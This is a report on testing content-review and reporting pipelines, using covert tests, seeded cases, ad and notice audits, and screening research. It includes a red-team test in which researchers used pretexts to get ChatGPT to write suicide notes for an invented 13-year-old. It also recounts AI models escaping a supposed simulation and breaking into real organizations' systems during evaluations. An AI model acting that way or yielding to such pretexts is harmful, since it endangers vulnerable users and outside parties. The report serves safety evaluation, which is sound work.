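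After the test, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers hand over their report within four weeks, and the defenders write their own. Within ten weeks of the end of the test, the two groups replay the events step by step. This may be the most valuable part for a review team. The records might show that a reviewer dismissed a case after 90 seconds, but only the reviewer can explain that the tool displayed just the last ten messages. The test has no pass mark, and the ECB describes such tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

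### Announced, unannounced and covert tests

Tests differ in how much the staff know, and this determines what the results mean.

| Kind of test | What staff know | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The date, and often the scenario | Whether staff know the procedure, and whether the tools and phone numbers work | Attention and speed on an ordinary day |
| Unannounced | That tests take place, but not when or with which cases | Miss rates and waiting times in normal work | How staff behave if they have never heard of tests |
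| Covert | Nothing, because only the control team knows | Whether anyone raises the alarm, how far it travels and what senior people decide | Whether staff would have done better with a warning |

The regulation requires covert tests because security staff who knew of one would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions". The results of an announced test may therefore overstate daily performance, but they are still useful for comparison with those of an unannounced test. Suppose reviewers correctly escalate 27 of 30 seeded cases in an announced test but only 15 of 30 similar cases in an unannounced one. They evidently know the rules, so more training would do little, and the company should look at their workload. If they escalate 15 in both tests, the rules or the training are probably at fault. With only ten cases in each test, a difference between nine and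 five could easily be due to chance.

Unannounced tests are usually enough for a review queue, since staff can agree in advance to be tested and the company can repeat the tests often. Covert tests have more drawbacks, but they are justified when the doubt is about senior people. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's leaders had overruled a recommendation to call the police, which the company denies. An unannounced test could not show whether executives overrule such recommendations, because an executive who suspects a test has a strong reason to approve the referral.

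Secrecy can also fail partway through a test. If a defender catches the testers, the control team may find a cover story or, as a last resort, continue with the defenders' knowledge. In the latter case, the later results come from an announced test, and the test report should give the date of the change.

### The Linux study

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the review process for Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, without telling the reviewers. These reviewers, called maintainers, are experienced programmers who read each proposed change, or patch, and accept or reject it. The researchers wanted to know whether maintainers would accept "hypocrite commits", patches that look useful but contain a hidden flaw.

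The researchers used two false identities and submitted five patches, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the Linux news site LWN. One was an ordinary repair that they sent from the wrong account by mistake. In another, the intended flaw did not work, so the patch was sound. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because of the bug.

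Three rejections are too few to establish a miss rate, and a maintainer who rejected a patch for some other reason may never have seen the flaw. Asking the maintainers afterwards what they had noticed, as in a replay, would have helped to show whether they saw the flaws.

In April 2021, the Linux community banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing. By then the university had sent five more patches from a different project, which its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes as poor work sent in good faith. The computer science department suspended the research on the day it learned the details, according to the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). People outside the research group could not be sure which of the university's earlier patches had been sent in good faith.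 Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that it took more than 80 developers to recheck over 150 patches, of which the community reversed 37. All this followed from a study with four deliberate submissions, none of which got past review. If one trusted developer had held a sealed list of the planted patches from the first day, most of the recheck would have been unnecessary.

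In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers apologized and explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then "be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". The European Commission gives essentially the same reason for keeping bank tests secret. The researchers' reasoning was sound, but they overlooked the option of telling only one or two senior developers, who could have blocked any flawed patch that a maintainer approved and told everyone at the end.

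Such an arrangement would have made the study much safer, but it would not have fully answered the complaint about consent. A bank's board can authorize tests on its employees, but the maintainers of Linux don't all work for one employer. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, wanted future ethics reviews at the university to "normally ensure the consent of those being experimented on", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. One solution is for researchers to announce that some patches in the coming year will contain planted flaws, without saying which, and let anyone who objects opt out. The maintainers might be more alert at first, but probably not for the whole year.

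Ethics boards do not reliably catch such problems. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* reports that people in the field generally don't regard computing experiments as subject to review by the boards that protect human subjects. A company testing its own reviewers would not normally consult such a board either, so someone on the control team has to ask the questions a board would ask. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes more practical remedies from the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, including internal review of patches before submission and a document on best practices.

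### Cathedral and Anthropic

The Minnesota researchers had no permission, but in October 2026 a dispute arose over a test for which the target had given general permission. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a program that invites outsiders to look for security flaws under set rules. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, had its AI agents search for flaws under this program. In less than 12 hours, they found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems through other companies' software. Cathedral's researchers reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models, among other data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarizes a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post had reviewed.

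In its draft, Cathedral presents the result as a warning to American companies. It argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations, and that defenses have fallen far behind new methods of attack. Cathedral also says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, HR and IT systems. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into the company's own software. Cathedral reached some business contacts and basic account records but no customer conversations, model code or model weights (the numbers that make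 up a trained model). Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Both sides have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he also said the problem was hard and that many companies share it. His view supports Cathedral's finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules, which depends on what its agents did and on the exact terms of the program.

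The bank method addresses each part of this dispute. A scope document would have specified whether the testers could attack suppliers' software. Anthropic can invite attacks on its own systems but can't give permission on behalf of another company, which is why the ECB advises banks to write a right to test into their contracts with suppliers. A complete log, shared with a control team every week, would have shown what the testers did and made the result more useful. Anthropic's monitoring detected some activity that its defenders apparently hadn't expected, and an announced drill could not have produced that evidence. But nobody can calculate what share of the activity the monitoring caught without a full list, and the two companies disagree about whether Anthropic has one.

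### A plan for a violent-threat queue

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its review queue for violent threats works. Software sends 400 flagged conversations a day to the queue, and each takes ten minutes on average to review. All figures in this plan are illustrative.

Within a few hours of a flag, the organization must be able to get a credible threat to someone who can refer it to the police. To test this, specialists from outside the company write 60 seeded cases. In 20, the user names a victim and a time. Another 20 build up slowly through innocent-looking questions, like those of the fired man. In the last 20, "novelists" write violent but harmless scenes. Without these, a team that escalated everything would get a perfect score. The specialists agree on the right answer to each case before the test. For the slow-building cases, the answer should be "an investigator reads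 the whole history", since experts may disagree about whether to call the police. Twenty cases of a type allow only a rough estimate. If reviewers miss four of them, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

The chief executive and a board member sign an authorization that sets the dates, the number of cases, the forbidden acts and the names of those who can stop the test. Lawyers check the rules on false reports, employment and privacy, and the contracts with any outside firm that supplies reviewers.

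The control team needs an engineer, a lawyer, someone responsible for staff welfare and a head with the power to interrupt senior colleagues. The ECB wants trusted contacts at the top of the escalation chain so that they can catch a false alarm, but people who know about the test can't be subjects of it, and the bank rules don't fully solve this problem. If the company wants to learn how its executives decide on referrals, it has to keep them out of the control team and find a contact outside their line of command. At OpenAI, for example, the chief strategy officer has said that both the investigators and the legal department report to him, so a board director might have to serve as the contact.

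Keeping a fictional case away from the police takes several barriers, because any one of them can fail:

- The cases contain no real person, address, phone number or workplace, so even a report that slips through cannot send armed officers to somebody's door.
- The engineer keeps a sealed list of the test accounts, and the referral software holds back any message about an account on it.
- Someone on the control team follows each open case at all hours, since a worried reviewer may simply pick up the phone.
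- The test accounts have no linked parents or trusted contacts whom the company's software could alert.

The control team can also give a senior police contact the test's code name and a number to call, in case a report gets through anyway. Nobody on the control team should pose as a police officer to maintain the scenario, because that is a crime in many countries. The test ends when a staff member tries to send the referral, and the control team records the time.

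The team has to test these barriers before the first case goes in. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), the models were working on a fictional scenario in which they had to retrieve secret information. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of what Anthropic, quoted in Capacity, called a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Two of the organizations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity. Testing the threat queue's barriers in advance means sending a harmless dummy referral through the real software and checking that it reaches the control team.

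Seeded cases also must not hold up real ones, which is difficult when reviewers have little spare time. Suppose the reviewers on duty have 70 working hours a day between them, and the 400 real cases take about 67, leaving just over three hours spare. Six seeded cases in one day would take up one of those hours. In standard queueing models, the average wait is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, so real cases would wait over 40% longer even though the workload had grown by only 1.5%. If the company spreads its 60 seeded cases over 12 weeks, there is less than one a day, and one extra case lengthens the average wait by about 5%.

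A reserve reviewer can remove most of the remaining delay. Each time a colleague opens a seeded case, the software gives the next real case to the reserve reviewer. The company can then test in a busy week, when the results are most informative, without making real users wait longer. Investigators also need a reserve, since a single seeded case could occupy one of them for a day.

The stop rules should be in writing before the test begins:

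| What happens | What the control team does |
|---|---|
| Someone tries to contact the police or another outsider | Tells that person about the test, blocks the message and records the time |
| A real high-priority case waits longer than 30 minutes | Withdraws the seeded cases until the queue recovers |
| An investigator starts looking for the invented user among real accounts | Reveals the test before anyone opens or bans a stranger's account |
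| A reviewer is visibly upset by a seeded case | Ends the case, explains it and offers support |
| A real attack or other emergency occurs | Ends the whole test |

After the replay, the team deletes the test accounts, removes the invented conversations from any data used to train classifiers, and subtracts the resulting bans and referrals from the company's published counts.

### Harm to staff and users

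Even a well-run test deceives people at work. This is much more acceptable if the company tells reviewers when they take the job that some cases will be invented and that it will use the results to fix procedures. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a collaborative approach in which people can be open about blind spots without blame. That requires a firm promise that nobody will lose pay or a job over an invented case. The promise must also bind contractors, since a firm that supplies reviewers may punish errors on its own. A company can reasonably make an exception for deliberate misconduct, such as closing cases without opening them.

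The full secrecy of a covert test is harder to justify because the staff have not agreed to any testing. Its defenders can argue that users are at risk if the pipeline fails, and that no other test shows how senior people act when they believe a threat is real. That argument is reasonable for a rare test of an important decision, but weak for routine checks on individual reviewers, where an unannounced test would be enough.

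Testing can also distress the testers who write disturbing material and the reviewers who read it. In the plan above, each of ten reviewers would see about six invented cases in 12 weeks, compared with roughly 40 real ones a day, so the test adds very little to what they read. Believing that an invented case is real may be a greater strain. A reviewer could lose sleep over a victim who doesn't exist, or learn weeks later that they had dismissed what looked like a murder plan. If reviewers treat a case as an emergency, the control team should therefore tell them the truth the same day, even if this spoils part of the test. The testers should also use the mildest text that still poses the problem. They cannot lawfully plant real images of child sexual abuse, so a test of that queue needs harmless stand-in files that the software treats as matches.

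The last risk is to privacy. Copying a real user's conversation into a seeded case would show that person's words to people who have no reason to read them, even though it would be the easiest way to make the case believable. Changing the name doesn't protect the user if the story is recognizable. The testers don't need to see the live queue, because the control team can tell them what happened to their own cases. The test also creates a record of how each reviewer performed, which is personal data too. The control team should remove the reviewers' names from this record after the replay, so that managers can't use it to decide whom to lay off.

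## What happens to a report sent in from outside?

Most online services have a form or button for reporting harmful content, and outsiders can test it without permission because companies invite the public to use it. In a covert outside test, a tester reports items of a known type without telling the company it is a test, and records when each report was sent and any response.

The tester measures replies, actions and delay, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. When Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI in 2025, the replies he received did not address what he had written. A company can also act without telling the sender. On social media, the tester can check whether the reported post is still online. A chatbot's answer is in a private conversation, so there is no public post to check. The company might correct the model or add protections to the account, and the sender might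 not notice either change.

### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's report form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin, using a VPN (software that can disguise a user's location) to appear to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings, except that they opted out of having the conversations used to train models. On September 16 they held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot was reluctant to answer, they sometimes gave a pretext. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

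The next day, the researchers chose the 20 most harmful answers and reported each separately through the web form that OpenAI provides for users in the EU. They marked every report "Violence and self-harm" and picked the matching subcategory. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, on September 24. It did not identify the report it was answering, did not address the chatbot's behavior and offered no next step.

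One reply to 20 reports is a rate of 5%, but with so small a sample the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of getting at least one reply if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and the same chance of getting at most one if it were at the top. On these figures, OpenAI was very unlikely to be answering half of such reports, but it could have been answering one in a hundred or one in five.

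That calculation assumes that the 20 reports were independent, but they probably weren't, because they came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. If OpenAI's software bundles everything that one user sends in a day into a single case, the reply of September 24 might have closed all 20 reports, and the response rate would be one out of one. A spam filter might also have held back a burst of 20 forms, although it would have let through a single report from a real child.

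Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. For n reports from one account, the effective size is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two reports' outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, CCDH's 20 reports carry about as much information as two independent ones. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single account, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval by an unknown amount.

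The 19 missing replies also don't prove that OpenAI did nothing. A reviewer may have read every report and passed the conversations to the people who train the model. But a child who had sent those reports would have waited two weeks without learning whether anyone had read them, and the single reply would not have told her much more. OpenAI tells British users that it aims to review and remove illegal content "as swiftly as possible", including after user reports. That promise has no deadline to test against, and an answer can harm a child without being illegal.

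The test also mattered to regulators. It appeared while the European Commission was considering whether to subject ChatGPT to the stricter rules that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets for services that pose a systemic risk (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*).

### Advertisements that never ran

Campaigners have tested social media companies in a similar way for years, often with larger samples. Global Witness, an environmental and technology watchdog, writes advertisements that break a platform's rules and schedules them for a future date. It waits for the platform's decision and then deletes the ads before anyone can see them. Ads differ from complaints, but both come from outside the company, which has to judge them against its own rules.

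The best-documented American test is in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. Before the 2022 midterm elections, Global Witness and a team at New York University sent ten English and ten Spanish ads containing false claims, such as a wrong election date, to each of three platforms. Ortutay's *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (2024) reports on a second American test. For India, Access Now and Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024) describes 16 false messages, each in English, Hindi and Telugu. Global Witness' *Ticked off* covers Ireland, and Global Witness (2024) also tested platforms before the British general election. Another campaign group, Eko, ran a similar test in Germany with ten ads. Swindle's *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* describes the test, and Ynetnews' *X and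 Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany* gives the results.

| Place and date | Content | Ads per platform | Ads approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | Election falsehoods | 20 | TikTok 18; Facebook 5, then 7 in a repeat; YouTube 0 | Cybersecurity for Democracy |
| South Africa, December 2023 | Hate speech against women journalists | 40 | Facebook 40; TikTok 40; YouTube 40, of which 21 with limits; X 38 | Global Witness |
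| India, February–March 2024 | Election falsehoods | 48 | YouTube 48 | Access Now and Global Witness |
| Ireland, 2024 | Election falsehoods | 16 | TikTok 16; YouTube 2; X 0 | Global Witness |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Election falsehoods | 4 | TikTok 0; YouTube 0 | Global Witness |
| United States, October 2024 | Election falsehoods and threats | 8 | TikTok 4; YouTube 4, none cleared to run; Facebook 1 | Ortutay |
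| Germany, 2025 | Hate speech | 10 | X 10; Meta 5 | Ynetnews |

The companies' main defense is that the testers stopped too early. Google said of the Indian ads that they "were deleted before our remaining enforcement reviews could take place". TikTok said in 2024 that its four approvals came from "the first stage of moderation". Access Now and Global Witness answered that they had waited up to a day, that YouTube says it reviews most ads within one business day, and that an advertiser can publish within hours. The tests show that a false ad could get clearance to run, but not how long it would have lasted. Testers can't find that out alone without showing the falsehoods to voters. A company could settle the question by running the ads through every later check without showing them to anyone.

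Meta objects to the sample size, calling the 2022 test "a very small sample" and the 2024 test "extremely limited in scope". The objection is reasonable where the results are mixed. When the testers sent the same ads to Facebook two days later from another account, its approvals of Spanish ads rose from two in ten to five in ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The objection also applies to good results, because a platform that rejects four ads out of four could still be approving up to 60% of similar ones. But the small sample doesn't explain why YouTube approved all 48 ads it was sent. Even if the three translations of each message count as one item, 16 approvals out of 16 implies that YouTube was approving at least 79% of such ads at the time. That figure applies only to blatant falsehoods from new accounts, not to political advertising in general.

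TikTok's reply about South Africa is the most useful one for anyone testing a pipeline. The company told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged the ads and that a human moderator had wrongly overridden it. From outside, the 40 approvals looked like a detection failure, and Global Witness blamed automated systems. If TikTok is right, better software would not have prevented the approvals.

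Testers can also misread a platform's signals. On X, the South African ads stayed "scheduled", which might have meant that nobody had reviewed them yet, so the researchers published three harmless but badly made ads from the same account. That seemed to start a review, after which X halted two of the hateful ads and left the rest.

In Global Witness's 2022 tests, YouTube rejected every false ad in the United States and approved every one in Brazil, although the ads were similar and submitted at the same time. Global Witness takes this as proof that platforms can enforce their rules when they choose to, but a choice about spending is only one explanation. Software trained mostly on English would produce much the same pattern, although YouTube's rejection of the Spanish ads suggests that language was not the whole problem. In August 2026, Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reported that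 Facebook had failed to catch election disinformation in ads there. Amnesty submitted the ads openly from London, which should if anything have made Facebook more suspicious.

### Hate speech notices in Europe

The EU tests the reporting process on a much larger scale. Since 2016, platforms that sign its code of conduct have agreed to let outside organizations notify them of apparently illegal hate speech and record what happens. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) reported that the share of notices companies reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022.

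A revised code asks platforms to review at least half of the notices they receive within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the first round of testing, held in November and December 2025, as "mystery shopping". The companies had agreed to take part, so the test was at most unannounced, not covert. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 organizations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. The platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within a day, which met the target, and removed 60.6% of the content. The Commission warns that it changed the method too much to compare these results with the better figures for 2020.

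Every platform that received notices, except X, regarded a significant share of them as debatable or mistaken. Many of the mistakes apparently came from organizations using the wrong reporting channel. Excluding such notices can change the removal rate considerably. TikTok received 362 notices and counted 241 as valid. The Commission's factsheet lists TikTok's removal rate as 83.8% for content reported through special channels for expert organizations and 67.7% for content reported through ordinary ones. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the reporting, puts the same two rates at 66.7% and 61.6%. INACH's data did not include two organizations, so the exclusions may not explain the whole gap.

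INACH's figures also show why replies and actions should be recorded separately. YouTube gave ordinary users feedback on 25.9% of their notices, while 26.9% of the content they reported came down. At least a few items therefore came down without YouTube telling the person who reported them, though uploaders may have deleted some themselves. Facebook gave feedback on 95.1% of notices and removed 60.4% of the content, so many users got a reply even though the content stayed up.

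A platform can assess a notice quickly and still leave the content online. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarizes the work of its member group digiQ, which found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess an ordinary user's notice but left nearly 80% of the content online. Facebook's median was 41 days. A tester who checked for replies for only two weeks, as CCDH did, would have recorded most of those Facebook notices as unanswered.

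It is unclear whether reporting as a recognized expert helps. DigiQ saw more than 85% of illegal content removed through specialized channels. In INACH's wider data, Facebook removed only 35.5% of what partner organizations reported, well below its rate for ordinary users, and Instagram removed 17.4%. Partners may save the special channel for difficult cases, which would lower its success rate even if reviewers there were more careful. INACH also concludes that removal through partner channels improved, but the previous year's rates in its *2024 Monitoring Report* (2024) were higher, at 71.7% for Facebook and 68.2% for Instagram.

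Language made a clearer difference in Malta, where no platform removed any text or video in Maltese, even though reporters translated Maltese comments for the platforms. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, reports that the organizations that do this work have grown more critical of the exercise itself over the years.

### Does the report cause the removal?

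A post can disappear for reasons unrelated to the tester's report. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) accounted for this by tracking posts for a month before doing anything about them. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its researchers found 232 Facebook posts they judged to be hate speech under international human rights standards, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya minority. Of these, 132 (57%) disappeared during the month of tracking.

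The researchers then reported the remaining 100 posts from inside Myanmar, using several ordinary accounts with no visible link to the organization. Facebook accepted three reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other eight. The researchers appealed every rejection, and about one appeal in seven succeeded. In the end, 84 posts stayed online. If the researchers had reported all 232 posts on the first day, they might have credited their reports with deletions that would have happened anyway.

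The waiting period limits the sample to the posts that Facebook's systems are least likely to remove. Three acceptances in 100 is therefore a fair estimate for posts that have survived a month, but reports of new posts might be accepted more often. The researchers also applied human rights law rather than Facebook's own rules, so some rejections may reflect a real disagreement. They reported particularly dangerous posts at once and left them out of the data. This was right, but it excluded some of the cases where a quick response matters most.

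Timestamps showed that Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The accepted ones had no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that software may have rejected reports automatically at a deadline, without anyone assessing them, but says that batch processing or some other routine could explain the times equally well. Only Facebook's records can show which explanation is right.

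### A stronger test of a report form

A better version of CCDH's test would include harmless controls. For every report of an answer that encourages self-harm, the testers would send one about a similar conversation in which the chatbot urged the girl to talk to an adult. A company that sent the same acknowledgment to both would score 100% for replies without having judged either report. Controls would also improve the ad tests by showing whether a platform blocks accurate information about voting. TikTok bans all political ads, so the controls there would have to be about something else, such as a library's opening hours.

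The reports should also come from many accounts. Suppose 60 accounts each send one harmful and one harmless report over six weeks, with 20 accounts in each of three languages. This makes the 60 harmful reports much closer to independent. If three lead to action, the 95% interval for the action rate is about 1% to 14%, compared with 0.1% to 25% for one in 20. Comparing the two reports from each account also shows whether the company is responding to the content or to the sender. But 60 new accounts may look like an attack, and reports about an invented child in danger take up reviewers' time, so a test of this size needs a control team inside the company.

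The control team can also supply the company's record of each report, which no outside test has. The record should show when the report arrived, whether software closed it, when a person opened it, what that person decided and what the company then did. With those five entries, the team can tell whether a report went unanswered because the form was lost, the queue was long, the reviewer made a wrong decision or the company fixed the problem without saying so. Each of these needs a different remedy. Access Now and Global Witness asked YouTube to publish similar details for rejected ads, including the stage at which each ad was rejected and what had triggered the review.

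People who send in a report can learn little from even an explicit decision without a record of how it was reached. During the 2026 Hungarian election, researchers referred a network of 105 apparently coordinated accounts to TikTok. According to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026), TikTok quickly closed the case as "no violations" without explanation, so the researchers could not tell whether anybody had examined the accounts.

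### Reports from security researchers

Companies also receive reports from people who look for flaws on purpose. A security researcher might find a way past a chatbot's safeguards and report it to the company, perhaps for a reward under a bug bounty program. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes advice from two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. The agencies welcome such programs but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work.

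If a hypothetical company received 200 reports a week and each took half an hour to check, triage would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. If one report in ten described a real and new flaw, 90 of those hours would go to the other reports. Checking each report faster would shorten the queue, but the company would dismiss more of the 20 reports that matter.

Checking a report is harder than it is for ordinary software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a bypass works in one in five attempts. A triager who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time and closing a valid report. Getting that risk below 5% takes 14 attempts. The agencies recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing conversations. An ID on OpenAI's reply to Mimi would have shown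 which report it answered.

They also advise companies to define the scope clearly and to deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting the public. Otherwise, in the first weeks, a company will receive many duplicate reports of flaws its staff already know about. Scope can cause disputes even in an established program, as it did between Anthropic and Cathedral.

A red team can test this intake by submitting three reports under an outside researcher's name: a real flaw that the company has found but not announced, a duplicate of an old report, and a convincing description of a bypass that doesn't work. The team then measures how long the real flaw takes to reach an engineer who can fix it, and whether the triager recognizes the other two. The triager's severity rating is harder to score. The agencies list severity rating as an open question, since the same bypass may be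 trivial in one product and dangerous in another, and the triager may not know where customers are using the model.

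## What do reviewers miss, and when does the queue overload?

Reviewers tend to miss serious cases more often when such cases are rare, and a review queue slows down well before its staff reach capacity. Outside testers can't tell these problems apart because they see only whether a report brought a reply or an action. A company can measure both by planting test cases and recording what happens to each one and how long it takes.

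### Planting a case with a known answer

Specialists first write cases in pairs, one that needs action and a harmless one that resembles it. For example, two men might each ask a chatbot when an office usually empties. One has just lost his job there, and the other is a cleaner planning his shifts. A reviewer who treats both men the same way has ignored the context.

At least three experts then judge each case separately before comparing answers. If they still disagree after discussing it, the case has no known answer, so the testers can't count any decision on it as an error, but they can use it to measure how much reviewers disagree.

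The control team submits the case from a test account with an ordinary-looking history. The reviewers' software should not mark it as a test. To test the reviewers alone, the team can place the case directly in the queue, but then it won't learn whether the software would have flagged the case for review.

Finally, the team scores misses and delay separately. Suppose 40 cases need action. Reviewers dismiss four and escalate 36, six of them after the deadline. The miss rate is 10%, but 25% of the cases got no action in time. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that reviewers escalate. Logging which messages each reviewer displayed can also help explain misses. A reviewer who never scrolled back to the crucial message may need more time or a better tool, while one who read it and still dismissed the case may need a clearer rule.

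### False threats at airports

Airports have a well-established version of this method, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they catch too few of the images.

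Screeners caught 88% of the projected threats at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. The researchers also asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic a sample of 600 images looked. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found these problems in 65% of the threats that the software had projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in bags. They knew that every image contained a false threat and had spent an hour learning what to look for, so they probably noticed more than they would have at work. When asked for a general impression, they said only 14% of the images looked artificial.

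A chatbot company's seeded cases can look fake too. For example, the account may be a day old, or the user may state a motive, a victim and a time in three well-spelled sentences. Reviewers could learn to recognize the tests and score well without getting better at recognizing threats. A simple check is to ask them afterward which cases they suspected were tests, and to calculate the miss rate with and without those cases.

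Even a realistic test can overstate how well reviewers perform. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners of up to 95%, compared with 12% for planted images. The figures come from different tests and can't be compared precisely, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a high score on planted images carries over to real attempts.

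### Why people miss what they rarely see

In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

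Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test that Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe ran with people who read mammograms. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common.

A particular kind of target can be rare even if targets as a whole are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have little reason to worry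 about missing an item, so the exact figures may not apply to professionals. Still, a reviewer who sees open threats every day but a slow-building one only twice a year is in a similar position.

The extra misses may occur because reviewers are worse at telling real threats from harmless cases, or because they need a conversation to seem more threatening before they escalate it. We can model a reviewer as privately scoring how threatening each conversation seems and escalating those above a line. The reviewer's sensitivity is how far apart the scores of real threats and harmless cases are, and the criterion is where the reviewer draws the line. If the two groups' average scores are two standard deviations apart, a line halfway between them catches 84% of the threats and wrongly escalates 16% of the harmless cases. Raising the line by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2% but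 lets half of the threats through, even though the reviewer can tell the groups apart as well as before.

In the experiments, the criterion changes much more than sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion shifted by 1.80 on a standardized scale on which 0.8 usually counts as large. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

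If the same is true of a review team, more training in what a threat looks like would do little good, because the reviewers already know but have become reluctant to call something a threat. That reluctance is sensible in most of life, and a strict threshold produces fewer total errors when nearly everything is harmless. OpenAI writes that it assumes the best of its users, which is a fair default for hundreds of millions of people. But a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary second reading, so the company has to set the threshold deliberately rather than leave it to habit.

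The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from people looking for objects in pictures. A reviewer of conversations decides what somebody means, which is closer to sorting things into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments that found the opposite effect. As one category became rarer, people who got no feedback widened their definition of it to include more borderline items. Reviewers who never hear how their cases turned out could therefore become too suspicious. A company can't know in advance whether its reviewers have become too suspicious or too lax, so it needs the harmless seeded cases as much as the threatening ones.

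How rare serious cases are in the queue, after the software has filtered out almost everything, also matters. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, so serious cases are not rare in the reviewer's queue. Most of the experiments on rare targets used rates of 2% to 5%, and threats of violence that justify calling the police could easily be rarer.

### Do planted cases make reviewers better?

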